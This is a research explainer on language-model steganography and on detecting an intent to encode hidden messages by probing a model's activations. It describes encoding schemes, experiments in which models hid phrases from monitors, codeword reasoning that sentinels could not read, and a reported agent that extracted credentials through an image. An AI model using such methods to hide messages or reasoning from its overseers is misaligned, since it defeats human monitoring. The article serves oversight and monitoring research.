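# Detecting a language model's intent to encode hidden messages from its internal activations

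## How can clean text carry a hidden message, and why look inside the sender?

Steganography hides a message inside ordinary-looking content so that an observer does not suspect a message exists. Encryption, by contrast, scrambles a message but leaves the scrambled text in plain view. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) illustrates steganography with the comic book *Asterix in Britain*, in which a smuggled barrel of magic potion travels among barrels of Gaulish wine. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. At most points in a sentence several words would fit, and the choice among them can carry information.

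People who supervise language models rely heavily on reading what the models write, including their written reasoning and their messages to other models. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, argued that steganography would undermine both kinds of reading. A model could carry a plan from one step to the next inside text that a human finds innocuous, and copies of a model could communicate unnoticed. If the text passes every test, one place left to look is the model's activations, the numbers it computes while writing. It is an open question whether activations reveal the encoding, and whether they can reveal an intention to hide something or only the hidden content. Research on this is recent and limited.

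### The prisoners' problem

The standard picture comes from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who in 1984 imagined two prisoners planning an escape through letters carried by a warden. The warden reads every letter and delivers only those that look ordinary. An obvious cipher would be stopped, so the prisoners have to write ordinary-looking letters from which the recipient can learn more than the warden can. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the warden with an auditor who watches text from a language model. The model is the sender, and the receiver is whoever knows the code, perhaps another copy of the model or a person outside. The hidden message is called the payload, and researchers usually measure its size in bits.

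How good does the disguise have to be? Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, a revision of work he first published in 1998, treated the warden's job as a hypothesis test. Given a text, the warden must decide whether it came from an innocent source C or from a message-bearing source S. Cachin measured security by the relative entropy between the two, now better known as the KL divergence:

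D(C‖S) = Σ P_C(x) · log( P_C(x) / P_S(x) )

The sum runs over every possible text x, where P_C(x) is the probability that the innocent source produces x and P_S(x) is the probability that the message-bearing source does. A value of zero means that the two sources produce each text with the same probability, so the warden can do no better than guess without opening the letter, even though the letters can carry a large payload. A higher value raises the limit on how well any test can perform. If D is 0.1 bits and the warden never accuses an innocent prisoner, no test of a single letter can catch more than 1 − 2^(−0.1), or about 7%, of the guilty ones.

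Text with a hidden message can be statistically identical to text without one. Scientific American's *AI Could Smuggle Secret Messages in Memes* describes an algorithm that its inventors called the first to hide messages in realistic text, images or audio with perfect security. The proof applies to machine-generated content, and another Scientific American article noted that a guarantee may be impossible for text that humans write. A hiding scheme can reproduce the exact probability that a text-generating program gives every next word, but nobody knows the exact distribution of human writing.

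### One bit per word

*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) gives a toy example of how word choice can carry bits. A vocabulary of four words is split into two buckets, with "cat" and "dog" standing for 1 and "run" and "jump" standing for 0. To send the bits 1, 0, the sender writes a word from the first bucket and then a word from the second, such as "cat" followed by "run" or "dog" followed by "jump". A receiver who knows the split can recover the bits, while other readers see only a sentence about an animal.

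Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have vocabularies of 100,000 or more. Half of such a vocabulary nearly always contains a token that fits the sentence, so the text can read naturally. At one bit per token and eight bits per letter, a four-letter password needs 32 tokens, which is a sentence or two. Splitting the vocabulary into n buckets instead of two lets each token carry log₂ n bits. With 1,024 buckets, each token carries 10 bits, but each bucket has far fewer tokens to choose from.

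Reading the message requires knowing how the tokens are split into buckets. In TrojanStego, an earlier scheme that Meier and colleagues published in 2025, a token's bucket depended on whether its number in the vocabulary was odd or even. Westphal and colleagues found that a standard classifier learned this rule from the outputs and recovered every bit. When they made the split depend on a secret key, the same kind of classifier did much worse. A warden can therefore fail to decode a message even when he correctly suspects there is one.

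### What current models do on request

Models can often hide a short message in ordinary text when asked, without special training. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller commercial models an everyday question, a private phrase of at most 20 characters and a coding rule, such as spelling out the phrase with the first letters of successive sentences. The prompt told the model to answer the question normally while hiding the phrase from a monitor. A second instance of the same model, given only the answer and the rule, then tried to recover the phrase. It succeeded in 1,270 of 2,400 cases (53%) for GPT-5.4-mini, 1,411 (59%) for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2,140 (89%) for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

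Those rates are a poor measure of concealment, because some of the replies contained strings of Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, which a human reader would spot at once. They are also an imperfect measure of encoding. Tailor and colleagues wrote a program that looks for the phrase directly in the text, and it found the phrase in 168 replies where the second instance had missed it. Decoding can also appear to succeed when the text doesn't carry the exact phrase. When the researchers changed one character of the encoded phrase in 58 replies, Gemini returned the original phrase 44 times and the altered one only four times, presumably because it corrected what it read into something sensible.

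In 706 of the 7,200 replies, the phrase could be reconstructed from patterns that the rule had not mentioned, and 675 of those replies came from Gemini. When told to use binary, for instance, Gemini often produced words whose lengths were even for each 0 and odd for each 1. Words of 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5 letters give 01110011, the standard code for "s". The checking program did not test for this at first. Adding this test and five others raised the share of Gemini's replies with a verifiable encoding from 42.8% to 71.0% and moved Gemini from last place to first. A monitor that looks only for known codes would also miss messages hidden in other patterns. Tailor and colleagues add that being able to reconstruct a phrase from a text does not prove that the model chose the pattern on purpose.

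Images gave a comparable result, with stronger models that were not given a code. According to the French technology site Clubic, in October 2026 Bryan Chan and three other researchers gave Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's most capable models, fifty short phrases in fifteen languages and told it to hide each one in an ordinary-looking picture. A second session of the model received only a screenshot and had to say whether the picture held a message and, if so, recover it. It recovered 39 of the 50. GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, recovered 44, though a gap of five in fifty is too small to rank the two. Fable mostly used height to encode its messages. In one drawing of a mountain lake at night, each star stands for a letter, and higher stars stand for letters later in the alphabet.

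The two sessions shared no key. The second wrote code to measure the objects in the picture and searched for a single rule that explained them. A warden could do the same. More generally, parties without a key have to settle on whatever each expects the other to pick by default, which game theorists call a focal point. The LessWrong post *how dangerous is encoded reasoning* notes that an eavesdropper can attack this by posing as one party and asking the other to choose a focal point.

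In all of these tests, a person had told the model to hide something. Arab48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يبتكر طرقًا لإخفاء المعلومات داخل الصور دون اتفاق مسبق* (2026) places the image study in the Singapore AI Safety Fellowship. It also reports the researchers' warning that the results do not show models starting to communicate secretly on their own, because the models had explicit instructions to hide messages or look for them. In the decoding session, the model had been told that a message was possible. According to Clubic, one internet user had to ask very leading questions before either model identified the phrase in the stars.

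Clubic mentions one case from outside the laboratory. During a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent turned a server's reply into an image and then decoded the image to obtain storage credentials. Clubic's description does not establish whether the agent intended to hide the data.

### Why tests on the text struggle

Cachin's warden knows what innocent letters look like. For language models that knowledge is mostly missing, and Anwar and colleagues point out that collecting it is circular, because assembling a sample of innocent reasoning text requires already knowing which texts are innocent. Oddness is a poor substitute for that knowledge, since quirks of training can make harmless text look strange and a well-hidden message can look normal.

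The problem is worse with fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new examples, usually to suit it to a particular job. Suppose a bank installs a model that a contractor has fine-tuned to write customer letters, and the bank worries that the model leaks passwords in them. Comparing the model with the base model, the same model before fine-tuning, would not settle the question, because all fine-tuning shifts word probabilities by design. The KL divergence would be well above zero whether or not the contractor was honest. A useful comparison would need a model fine-tuned for the same letters without the secret channel, which the bank does not have.

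Westphal and colleagues tried to show how little a sender could shift its word probabilities and still carry a message. Let P be the base model's probabilities for the next word and Q the sender's, and suppose the payload requires a certain word to become the sender's top choice. The smallest change that does this raises the needed word's probability and lowers those of the words above it until they tie. Each word in the tie receives the geometric mean r of their old probabilities, and every other word keeps its value. Z is the total of these new values before they are rescaled to sum to one. With n buckets, the average divergence D(Q‖P) is at least (n−1)/n times the average of log(1/Z).

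Westphal and colleagues give an example in which the top word has probability 0.5, the needed word comes second with 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 is spread over other words. Then r = √(0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.387 and Z ≈ 2 × 0.387 + 0.2 ≈ 0.974, so the divergence is at least about 0.026 nats per token. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) They give this figure for 1,024 buckets, or 10 bits per token, and say it is much lower than fine-tuning would produce.

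The example does not support that many bits. If all 1,024 buckets are equally likely to be required, the bucket with the second most likely word is required only about once in 1,024 times. The needed word is nearly always among those that share the remaining 0.2 of probability, which is spread over 1,022 buckets and gives each about 0.0002. If the needed word has that probability, then under the same rule it must tie with both of the leading words, so r is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.0002, about 0.031, and Z falls to about 0.29. The floor is then roughly 1.2 nats per token, nearly fifty times the published figure.

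The argument does hold at one bit per token, the rate Westphal and colleagues used in their experiments, though it fails for the sender in the example, which hides far more per token. With two buckets, the required one contains the most likely word half the time, so the sender doesn't have to choose a different word. The rest of the time, the second most likely word is a realistic candidate. With the same probabilities as before, the average floor is about 0.013 nats. Even that adds up over a long text, and a defender who could query the model freely and knew how an honest version would behave might well notice, so the sender is protected mostly because nobody has the honest version.

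Their second bound concerns perplexity, a common measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of two is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss between two words. They prove that the sender's perplexity, measured against the base model, is at least 2^((n−1)/n), where n is the number of buckets. That is 1.41 for two buckets and just under 2 for 1,024. This is because the sender can split its probability equally between the needed word and the base model's most likely word, which gives a perplexity of two. In one case in n, those are the same word, and the perplexity is one.

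Both results are only lower bounds, though. They show that a sender does not mathematically have to look strange, but not that real senders look normal. In the experiments, most of the fine-tuned senders wrote coherent text, with rises in perplexity and divergence that Westphal and colleagues judge typical of heavy fine-tuning. One model, a fully retrained version of Ministral 8B, wrote noticeably worse. Senders trained only to hide messages also lost an average of 9 to 33 percentage points across four standard tests of knowledge and common sense, which a customer would probably notice. A second set of senders still carried the secrets but lost much less, about 3 to 12 points excluding the Ministral case.

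Anwar and colleagues propose measuring how much a text helps its readers instead of judging the text itself. They compare a receiver who may know the code with a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that does not. If access to the text raises the receiver's success on some task by 30 points and the sentinel's by 5, the steganographic gap is 25 points, and five-sixths of the text's usable information is reaching only the receiver. This can work even when the text is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary text, but the auditor must be able to measure the receiver's behaviour. In the bank's case, the receiver is a stranger with a key who reads the letters at home, so the auditor can examine only the sender.

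### Inside the sender

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector, then passes it through a series of layers, each of which updates the vector using the vectors of earlier tokens. These vectors are the model's activations. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Westphal and colleagues tested, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so even a short reply produces millions of numbers to inspect. The model uses the last layer's vector to calculate the probability of every possible next token.

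Whether activations can help depends on who does the encoding, and in much of the technical literature, it is outside software rather than the model. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) counts the time to produce each token as the language model's computation plus that of a steganographic algorithm, which does the sampling. The model supplies probabilities for the next word as usual, and the algorithm picks a word according to the hidden message. The model never receives the message and computes nothing about it. Its activations will reflect each chosen word once it is in the text, but they need not contain anything that the text doesn't. The intention to hide a message belongs to whoever runs the software, so the model is the wrong place to look for it.

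When the model itself encodes the message, the message must pass through its activations. Suppose the text written so far stays the same and only the secret in the prompt changes, so that the next bit to send is 0 instead of 1. A working sender must now favour "run" where it favoured "cat". The model's probabilities are a fixed calculation on the last layer's activations, so the activations must differ wherever the secret changes the choice of word. This guarantees only that there is a difference, which need not be simple enough for any particular method to detect. The difference also need not have anything to do with hiding, since a model that isn't hiding anything but has read a password in its prompt will also have activations that depend on the password.

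Tools make the two cases harder to separate. Tailor and colleagues cite work in which access to tools helps models implement sophisticated schemes. A model that calls a program to encode a message doesn't have to work out the encoding itself, but its decision to call the program still passes through its activations.

Researchers usually read activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier or regressor that predicts a property from a weighted sum of their values. They run the model on many examples where they know the answer, save the activation vector h at a chosen layer and token, and fit weights w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b is high for one class and low for the other. Training the probe doesn't change the model. The probe's simplicity is an advantage because a more powerful classifier might compute the property itself, using information that the model never combined.

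A payload probe is meant to recover the hidden message, while an intent probe is meant to detect whether the sender is deliberately encoding one, regardless of its content. What "deliberately" should mean for a language model needs a separate argument. Westphal and colleagues trained payload probes, which generally recovered secrets more accurately from their fine-tuned senders than from the base models.

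Three numbers describe how well such a detector works. Recall is the share of guilty cases it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. Lowering the threshold for an alarm raises both. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random guilty case above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

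A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. If every text with a payload scored above 95% of the texts without one and below the other 5%, the AUROC would be 0.95, but a threshold strict enough for a 1% false-positive rate would catch none of the payloads. When payloads are rare, false alarms also make up a larger share of all alarms. Suppose 10 letters in 10,000 carry a payload, and a probe has 90% recall with a 1% false-positive rate. It flags nine letters with a payload and about a hundred without one, so only about one in twelve flagged letters carries a payload.

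## What would count as intent to hide a message?

Suppose again that a bank's letter-writing model leaks passwords to a stranger who has the key. An investigator could find four things in the model's activations: the password, the computation that makes the choice of words depend on the password, a plan to encode it, and an aim to keep the bank from noticing. Only the aim is what people ordinarily mean by an intent to hide. When a researcher tells a model to hide a phrase and the model complies, all four may be present, and a detector trained on such cases could be responding to any of them.

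### Four things a detector could find

Finding the payload in a model's activations is the weakest evidence of intent, because an honest model that has only read a password can hold it there too. A model that is trying to pass on hidden content can also hold that content but fail to get it into the text. *NEST* (2026), a study of 34 models, treats working out a hidden result and embedding it in an answer to an unrelated question as separate skills. It tests embedding alone by giving the model a known sequence of numbers. Current frontier models could not sustain both skills at once, and in every comparison they did worse than when they wrote meaningless filler.

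Encoding starts when the payload affects the choice of words in the way the code requires. This doesn't require a plan, meaning a representation, formed before the words are written, that they will carry a message. Fine-tuning could make encoding a reflex, so that at each token the model favours the half of the vocabulary that matches the next bit, while nothing in its activations represents a code, a receiver or an observer. In one of their prompt formats, Westphal and colleagues used an instruction, such as "Write a short story about", followed by "secret: abcd", with no mention of hiding or encoding. It is not known whether the resulting senders encode purely by reflex, but their task required nothing more.

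A model can plan to encode a message without wanting to conceal it. Suppose a father asks for a birthday poem whose lines begin with the letters of his daughter's name. The model may have to plan several lines ahead to make the letters work, and the name is technically a payload, but nobody is trying to deceive anyone. The same can be true of a watermark, a statistical pattern that a provider puts into its model's text so that it can recognise the text later. Readers can't see the pattern, but the provider may publicly announce that every text carries one. If separate software adds the watermark while choosing the words, the model isn't encoding anything. A model trained to produce the pattern itself does encode, but it doesn't need to represent anyone from whom the pattern should be hidden.

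A model can also aim to conceal information without encoding it. Another of Westphal and colleagues' formats opens with the instruction "Never mention the key in your response," which a model can obey by leaving the key out.

### Would the model stop if encoding were pointless?

One way to distinguish an aim from a reflex is to ask what would make the behaviour stop. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define intention. An agent intended to bring about an outcome if some other action would have served the agent at least as well, had that action been certain to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if he were going to receive it anyway. He would still have lit the fire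 if the car were already going to be destroyed, so destroying it was a side effect.

In symbols, let π be what the agent does, π′ an alternative, and U the agent's expected utility. Leaving aside a refinement for chance events, the agent intended the outcome O if

U(π) ≤ U(π′, with O fixed as it would be under π)

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the inequality. The second condition keeps side effects like Alice's car from slipping in alongside the real reasons.

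Suppose getting the password to the stranger is worth 10 to the bank's model, encoding loses 1 because the letter reads slightly worse, and the bank blocks any letter in which it notices a password. Encoding is then worth 9 and an honest letter 0. If the stranger were certain to get the password anyway, an honest letter would be worth 10, more than encoding, so the model encodes in order to deliver the password. That comparison can't show whether the model also aims to escape notice, because an honest letter escapes notice too. Comparing encoding with writing the password openly can show this. Writing it openly is worth 0 because the bank blocks the letter, but would be worth 10 if the bank were certain not to notice. Since 10 is more than the 9 from encoding, escaping notice is part of the model's reason for encoding. In the birthday poem, by contrast, a guarantee that nobody would spot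 the name would give the model no reason to write a different poem.

Nobody knows what utilities a language model has, if it has any, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which they guarantee the outcome and check whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to a program trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it kept running to the right. It had learned to run right because doing so used to earn coins, but getting the coin was not, on its own, the reason it ran. A second program, trained with coins in many places, changed course when the coin moved, so it passed the test. If a sender keeps encoding after a prompt tells it that the stranger already has the password, it resembles the first program.

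The test can go wrong, however. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the added sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Testing a sender could easily cause similar problems, because telling a model that the auditor has gone home also tells it that there is an auditor, and a capable model might not believe the statement. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and utility-based definitions agree only for agents that respond optimally to every such change, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how closely language models meet this condition.

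Researchers also disagree about whether a reflex can count as intent. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) draws on the legal philosopher Antony Duff, for whom someone acts with an intention if they want a result, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning. The paper suggests that a system rewarded for a result could be said to desire it, but concedes that this may stretch the notion of belief too far. On this reading, a sender that was rewarded whenever its messages got through might intend to deliver them even if it now encodes messages regardless of circumstances. Ward and colleagues' version is more useful for a detector, though, because a probe reads what a model computes now, and a purpose that existed only in training need not appear there.

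Side effects are a harder case because accounts of intent treat them differently. Suppose a model's written reasoning drifts into a shorthand that no human can follow, because shorthand is quicker, and the model has some representation that humans can't follow it. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the model does not intend to be unreadable. Hal Ashton, whose requirements for a definition of intent in algorithms they discuss, would count near-certain side effects as indirectly intended, such as the passengers' deaths when someone bombs a plane for the insurance. The shorthand is a problem for an overseer who needs to read the reasoning, whether or not the model intends to be unreadable.

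### Defining the problem by its effects

If a model's output leaks a bank's passwords, the bank may not care what the model intended. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* that collusion usually means a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a benefit to the colluders at someone else's expense. In *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023) kept only the benefit at someone else's expense when defining collusion between AI agents. They did not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions, and the harm occurs whether or not the agents act in secret.

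One definition calls a change in agents' joint behaviour collusive if it leaves every colluder better off and every victim worse off. If such a change raises two pricing agents' payoffs from 5 to 7 each and lowers their customer's from 6 to 1, the agents have colluded under this definition, regardless of their internal computations.

Rose and colleagues object that this brings intention back in, because it requires a known utility for each agent. That seems too strong, since an outsider can count an agent's profits without assuming that the agent was pursuing them. Their narrower complaint, that a language model has no obvious equivalent of profit, is more convincing. They point to the Hugging Face break-in, which left no agent worse off but harmed a company outside the system. Under their own definition, the platform's operator decides which actions are harmful, and a group colludes if its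 members have communicated and then take such actions. They would like to require also that the communication caused the actions, but checking this means rerunning events without the messages. An investigator often can't do that, so they require only correlation.

Applied to hidden messages, an effects-based definition would treat the reflex and the schemer alike, and the bank would not have to settle what models want. But it would miss every attempt that fails. *Colosseum* (2026), an auditing framework that also infers collusion from behaviour rather than intent, reports that evidence from agents' actions can diverge from evidence in their conversations, revealing cases of hidden collusion and of collusion that was only attempted. A model that tries to smuggle out a password and garbles it has done no damage, but its owner would want to know. Ashton likewise requires that whether an agent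 intended a result should not depend on whether it succeeded. Waiting for effects is also a problem because a monitor that reads activations is most valuable before the stranger has used the password.

### What the receiver can use and the overseer cannot

Anwar and colleagues also look at effects, but at effects on readers. Their definition starts with a task that has a known right answer Y and a way of scoring attempts at it. Let X be the question and Z the suspect text. For some class of readers V, U_V(Y | X) is the best average score that any reader in the class can reach from the question alone, and U_V(Y | X, Z) is the best score with the text as well. The difference is the text's usable information for those readers:

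I_V = U_V(Y | X, Z) − U_V(Y | X)

A text in French has no usable information for readers who know no French, however informative it is to others. The steganographic gap is this figure for the receiver minus the same figure for the sentinel, which doesn't know the code. Dividing the gap by the receiver's figure gives a normalised version:

normalised gap = 1 − I_sentinel / I_receiver

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a series of coin flips while using codewords in their written reasoning. One model wrote "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Access to this reasoning raised the model's own accuracy on the final state of the coin by 52 percentage points. The same text raised the accuracy of a sentinel that had learned only "Sun" and "Moon" by 37 points. The normalised gap is 1 − 37/52, or about 0.29, which means the sentinel could not use about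 29% of the usable information. For a sentinel that had learned no codewords, the normalised gap was 0.92.

The measure also sensibly excludes a code that everyone can read. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summaries, using data in which English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted. The training rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants, and it penalised explicit mentions of nationality. The summaries therefore encoded the decision in their tone. But the original model, acting as sentinel, could predict the decision from them as well as the trained model could, with 88% accuracy. There was no positive gap, so this was not steganography, even though the training had discouraged openness. In an earlier, similar experiment by Farquhar and colleagues,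 the model first used a public code like this one and moved to a private code after much more training.

A text may favour the receiver because the sender hid something in it or because the sentinel is less capable, just as a terse proof is more useful to a mathematician than to a schoolchild. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can't show which explanation is right. They suggest trying several sentinels of different abilities, since a gap that persists even with strong ones is better evidence of a code. Even then, the gap wouldn't show whether the sender encoded the message by reflex or on purpose, because the receiver gets the same information either way.

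The result also depends on the task. Anwar and colleagues scrambled reasoning with Rot13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet. The gap stayed near zero for maths answers because Rot13 leaves digits unchanged, so an auditor who checked only those would have found nothing. The gap rose sharply when the task was to spot remarks suggesting the model knew it was being tested.

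### Hiding that nobody asked for

*The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues, 2025) examines models in realistic scenarios where hidden reasoning is likely but no prompt asks for it. It reports detecting the models' intention to hide their reasoning, as well as measuring how well they hid it. The models' abilities were rudimentary, both in how much they could hide and in how securely, but improved markedly when they were given an explicit algorithm.

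A test that doesn't ask the model to hide anything is better than one that does, because a model that hides a message on request may only be following instructions. If the model hides a message unasked, the cause must be the scenario or its training. Training could be the cause here, since Karpov and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to get models to develop covert codes. A model trained this way might hide messages out of habit. The scenario could also act as a request if it hints at secrecy so strongly that the model treats the hint as an instruction.

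A behavioural test of this kind can show that a model hides messages without being asked to. To establish intent in Ward and colleagues' sense, it would also have to show that the same model stops hiding them when there is nobody to hide them from, or nothing to gain. Even then, the test would not show what the model represents internally while it hides a message. Finding that would require a separate probe, which could be trained on examples from the test.

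### Which of the four the labels mark

A probe picks up whatever separates the two groups of examples in its training data, so the examples without intent to hide a message need to be chosen as carefully as those with it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the same problem for lying. Calling a behaviour strategic deception requires a judgement about what the system would have done in other situations. A stick insect is adapted to mislead birds, but it isn't deceiving them strategically, and the same may be true of a model that hides messages by reflex.

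| Guilty cases | Innocent cases | What the label marks |
|---|---|---|
| Letters written with one password in the prompt | Letters written with a different password | Payload |
| A model fine-tuned to encode | Its base model on the same prompts | Encoding, mixed with everything else the fine-tuning changed |
| A model told to hide a phrase | The same model without that request | The request, and a plan if the model complies |
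| A model told to hide a name in an acrostic | The same model asked for the acrostic openly | A request for concealment |
| A model that hides unasked when hiding pays | The same model when hiding gains nothing | An aim to conceal, if the hiding stops |

Westphal and colleagues' prompts contain the secret in plain text, so a base model given the same prompt also receives the secret, along with any instruction not to mention the key. The secret or the instruction alone therefore can't explain a difference between the base model and the fine-tuned one. The difference could come from the encoding or from a change of style introduced by fine-tuning, and neither would be evidence of a plan or an aim.

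Another difficulty is that a model told to hide a phrase may be doing something closer to playing a role. The deception paper raises a similar question about whether role-playing a deceptive character counts as strategic deception. The acrostic comparison holds the code and the payload constant, but it requires mentioning secrecy in only one of the prompts, so a probe could learn to detect that wording instead of intent. Rose and colleagues found that probes trained on instructed collusion transferred only partly to collusion that arose without instruction.

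Comparing the same model with and without a reason to hide a message comes closest to isolating intent. Data for this comparison are also the hardest to collect, because the model must hide things unprompted and the experimenter must be able to remove its reason without alerting it. One workaround in the deception paper is to detect whether a model knowingly states something false, instead of trying to detect intent. The equivalent for hidden messages would be to train a probe to detect encoding and have a human investigator determine its purpose.

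## How would a probe for encoding intent be built and tested?

Examples of models hiding messages unasked are scarce, so a researcher building an intent probe would probably start with models that hide messages on instruction. Several teams have published probes for deception, collusion and misuse, and most of their methods apply here too, but their training sets do not separate encoding from secrecy. The two-by-two training set proposed here is based on reasoning about published failures, and nobody has yet shown that it works.

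### Four kinds of example

The simplest training set would contrast replies that hide a phrase with ordinary replies. In that set, encoding, secrecy and an unusual instruction would always occur together, so the probe could be detecting any of them.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a model was given a secret bit and had to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either. Jayabahu tested such a probe on a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B that had been trained with rewards to lie to every rival. Its AUROC for the true bit was 0.006 on rival trials, which means it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. Adding rival trials to the training set raised the AUROC to 1.000. The larger set also had about twice as many examples, which confounds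 the comparison, and the prompt stated the bit outright, so the probe may have been reading a retained copy. But the result does show that when two labels always match in training, we can't tell from a perfect training score which one the probe has learned.

A probe for encoding intent needs examples in which the labels for encoding and secrecy differ. Suppose every prompt contains an everyday question and a short private phrase, and the instructions vary as follows.

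| | The reader must not notice | Everything is in the open |
|---|---|---|
| The reply encodes the phrase | The model must hide the phrase in the first letters of its sentences. This is the guilty case. | The user asks for an acrostic of the phrase. This removes the code, and the planning it takes, as a clue. |
| The reply does not encode the phrase | The model must answer without revealing the phrase. This removes secrecy, and talk of secrecy, as a clue. | The user asks the model to quote the phrase. This removes the phrase itself, and passing it on, as a clue. |

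A probe that classifies all four kinds of example correctly may still not have found a single representation of intent. Suppose encoding adds 1 to its score and secrecy adds 1. Covert encoding then scores 2, an open acrostic and a kept secret each score 1, and an open quotation scores 0. A threshold of 1.5 separates covert encoding from the other three, even though the probe is only adding the contributions of two separate features. This probe would raise a false alarm whenever secrecy alone added more than 1.5.

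A researcher can test for this by comparing average activations. The average for covert encoding minus the average for open acrostics gives the effect of secrecy when the model is encoding. The average for kept secrets minus the average for open quotations gives the effect of secrecy when the model isn't encoding. If the two differences match, the averages give no evidence of anything beyond encoding plus secrecy. If they don't match, the activations contain something specific to covert encoding, though it could be the wording of the instruction.

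*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that the choice of contrasting system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, explained 70.6% of the variance in how well deception probes performed, while the choice of training data explained 2.5%. The paper concludes that probes learn patterns of intent, but probes that learned the wording of the prompts would produce the same numbers. Each of the four kinds of example therefore needs many differently worded instructions.

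The training data also needs to be balanced for other clues that a probe could learn instead of intent. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 conversations to detect statements that a model believes to be false. They used equal numbers of true and false cases, controlled for length and number of messages, and capped each source at 8,000 examples. Performance on an unfamiliar task was still improving at the full training set size, so a few hundred acrostics are unlikely to be enough.

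A program should also check which replies contain the phrase, since models often fail to encode when told to. It would make sense to leave the failures out of training and use them as a test. If the model tried to hide a phrase and garbled it, an intent probe should flag the reply, but a probe for successful encoding should not. It is difficult to tell a garbled attempt from no attempt.

### From activations to an alarm

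Researchers disagree about which layers to record. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used one layer halfway through the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues used six, spread between 30% and 90% of the way through. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, joined the activations from every layer into one long vector and got worse results with fewer layers.

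Jayabahu's work gives a reason not to rely on early layers. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe could read a bit stated in the prompt by layer 4. But when the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe did no better than chance up to layer 16, and its score reached 1.000 only in later layers. A model also has to work out a plan to encode, so a probe that succeeds in the first few layers is probably detecting the instruction rather than the plan.

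The researcher can record activations while the model writes, or replay the finished reply through it afterwards. If the model and prompt are the same, both methods give the same activations apart from rounding. This doesn't hold when the text is replayed through a different model. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes feeding transcripts from Google's Gemini into GLM-4.7-Flash and probing GLM's activations. Such a probe may recognise falsified work, but it can't show what Gemini computed while producing it.

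There are two common ways to fit the weights in the score w·h + b. The simpler one, difference of means, takes the average vector m₁ for the guilty cases and m₀ for the innocent ones, and sets

w = m₁ − m₀,  b = −w·(m₁ + m₀)/2

which puts a score of zero halfway between the averages. Logistic regression instead converts the score to a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights.

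Suppose one activation equals a number representing the text's topic, plus 1 if the model is encoding a message, and a second activation equals the topic number alone. If topics are balanced across the encoding and non-encoding examples, difference of means puts all its weight on the first activation, so its score varies with the topic. Logistic regression can remove the topic by subtracting the second activation from the first. That flexibility is a risk when a probe has thousands of weights and only a few hundred training examples, because many accidental patterns will fit the data. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that logistic regression worked best among several methods for detecting deception.

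The probe scores every token, and these scores must be combined into one score for the reply. Suppose 32 consecutive tokens in a reply of 1,000 carry a four-letter password, and the probe scores each of them at 3 and every other token at −1. The mean is −0.87, barely above the −1 of an innocent reply. The maximum is 3, but one stray token in an innocent reply could also produce that. The highest average over any ten consecutive tokens is 3 for the password and only −0.6 for the stray token. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) covers all three options, along with averages whose weights the probe learns. The best choice will depend on the code, because a ten-token average would dilute the signal from an acrostic, which affects only one word per sentence.

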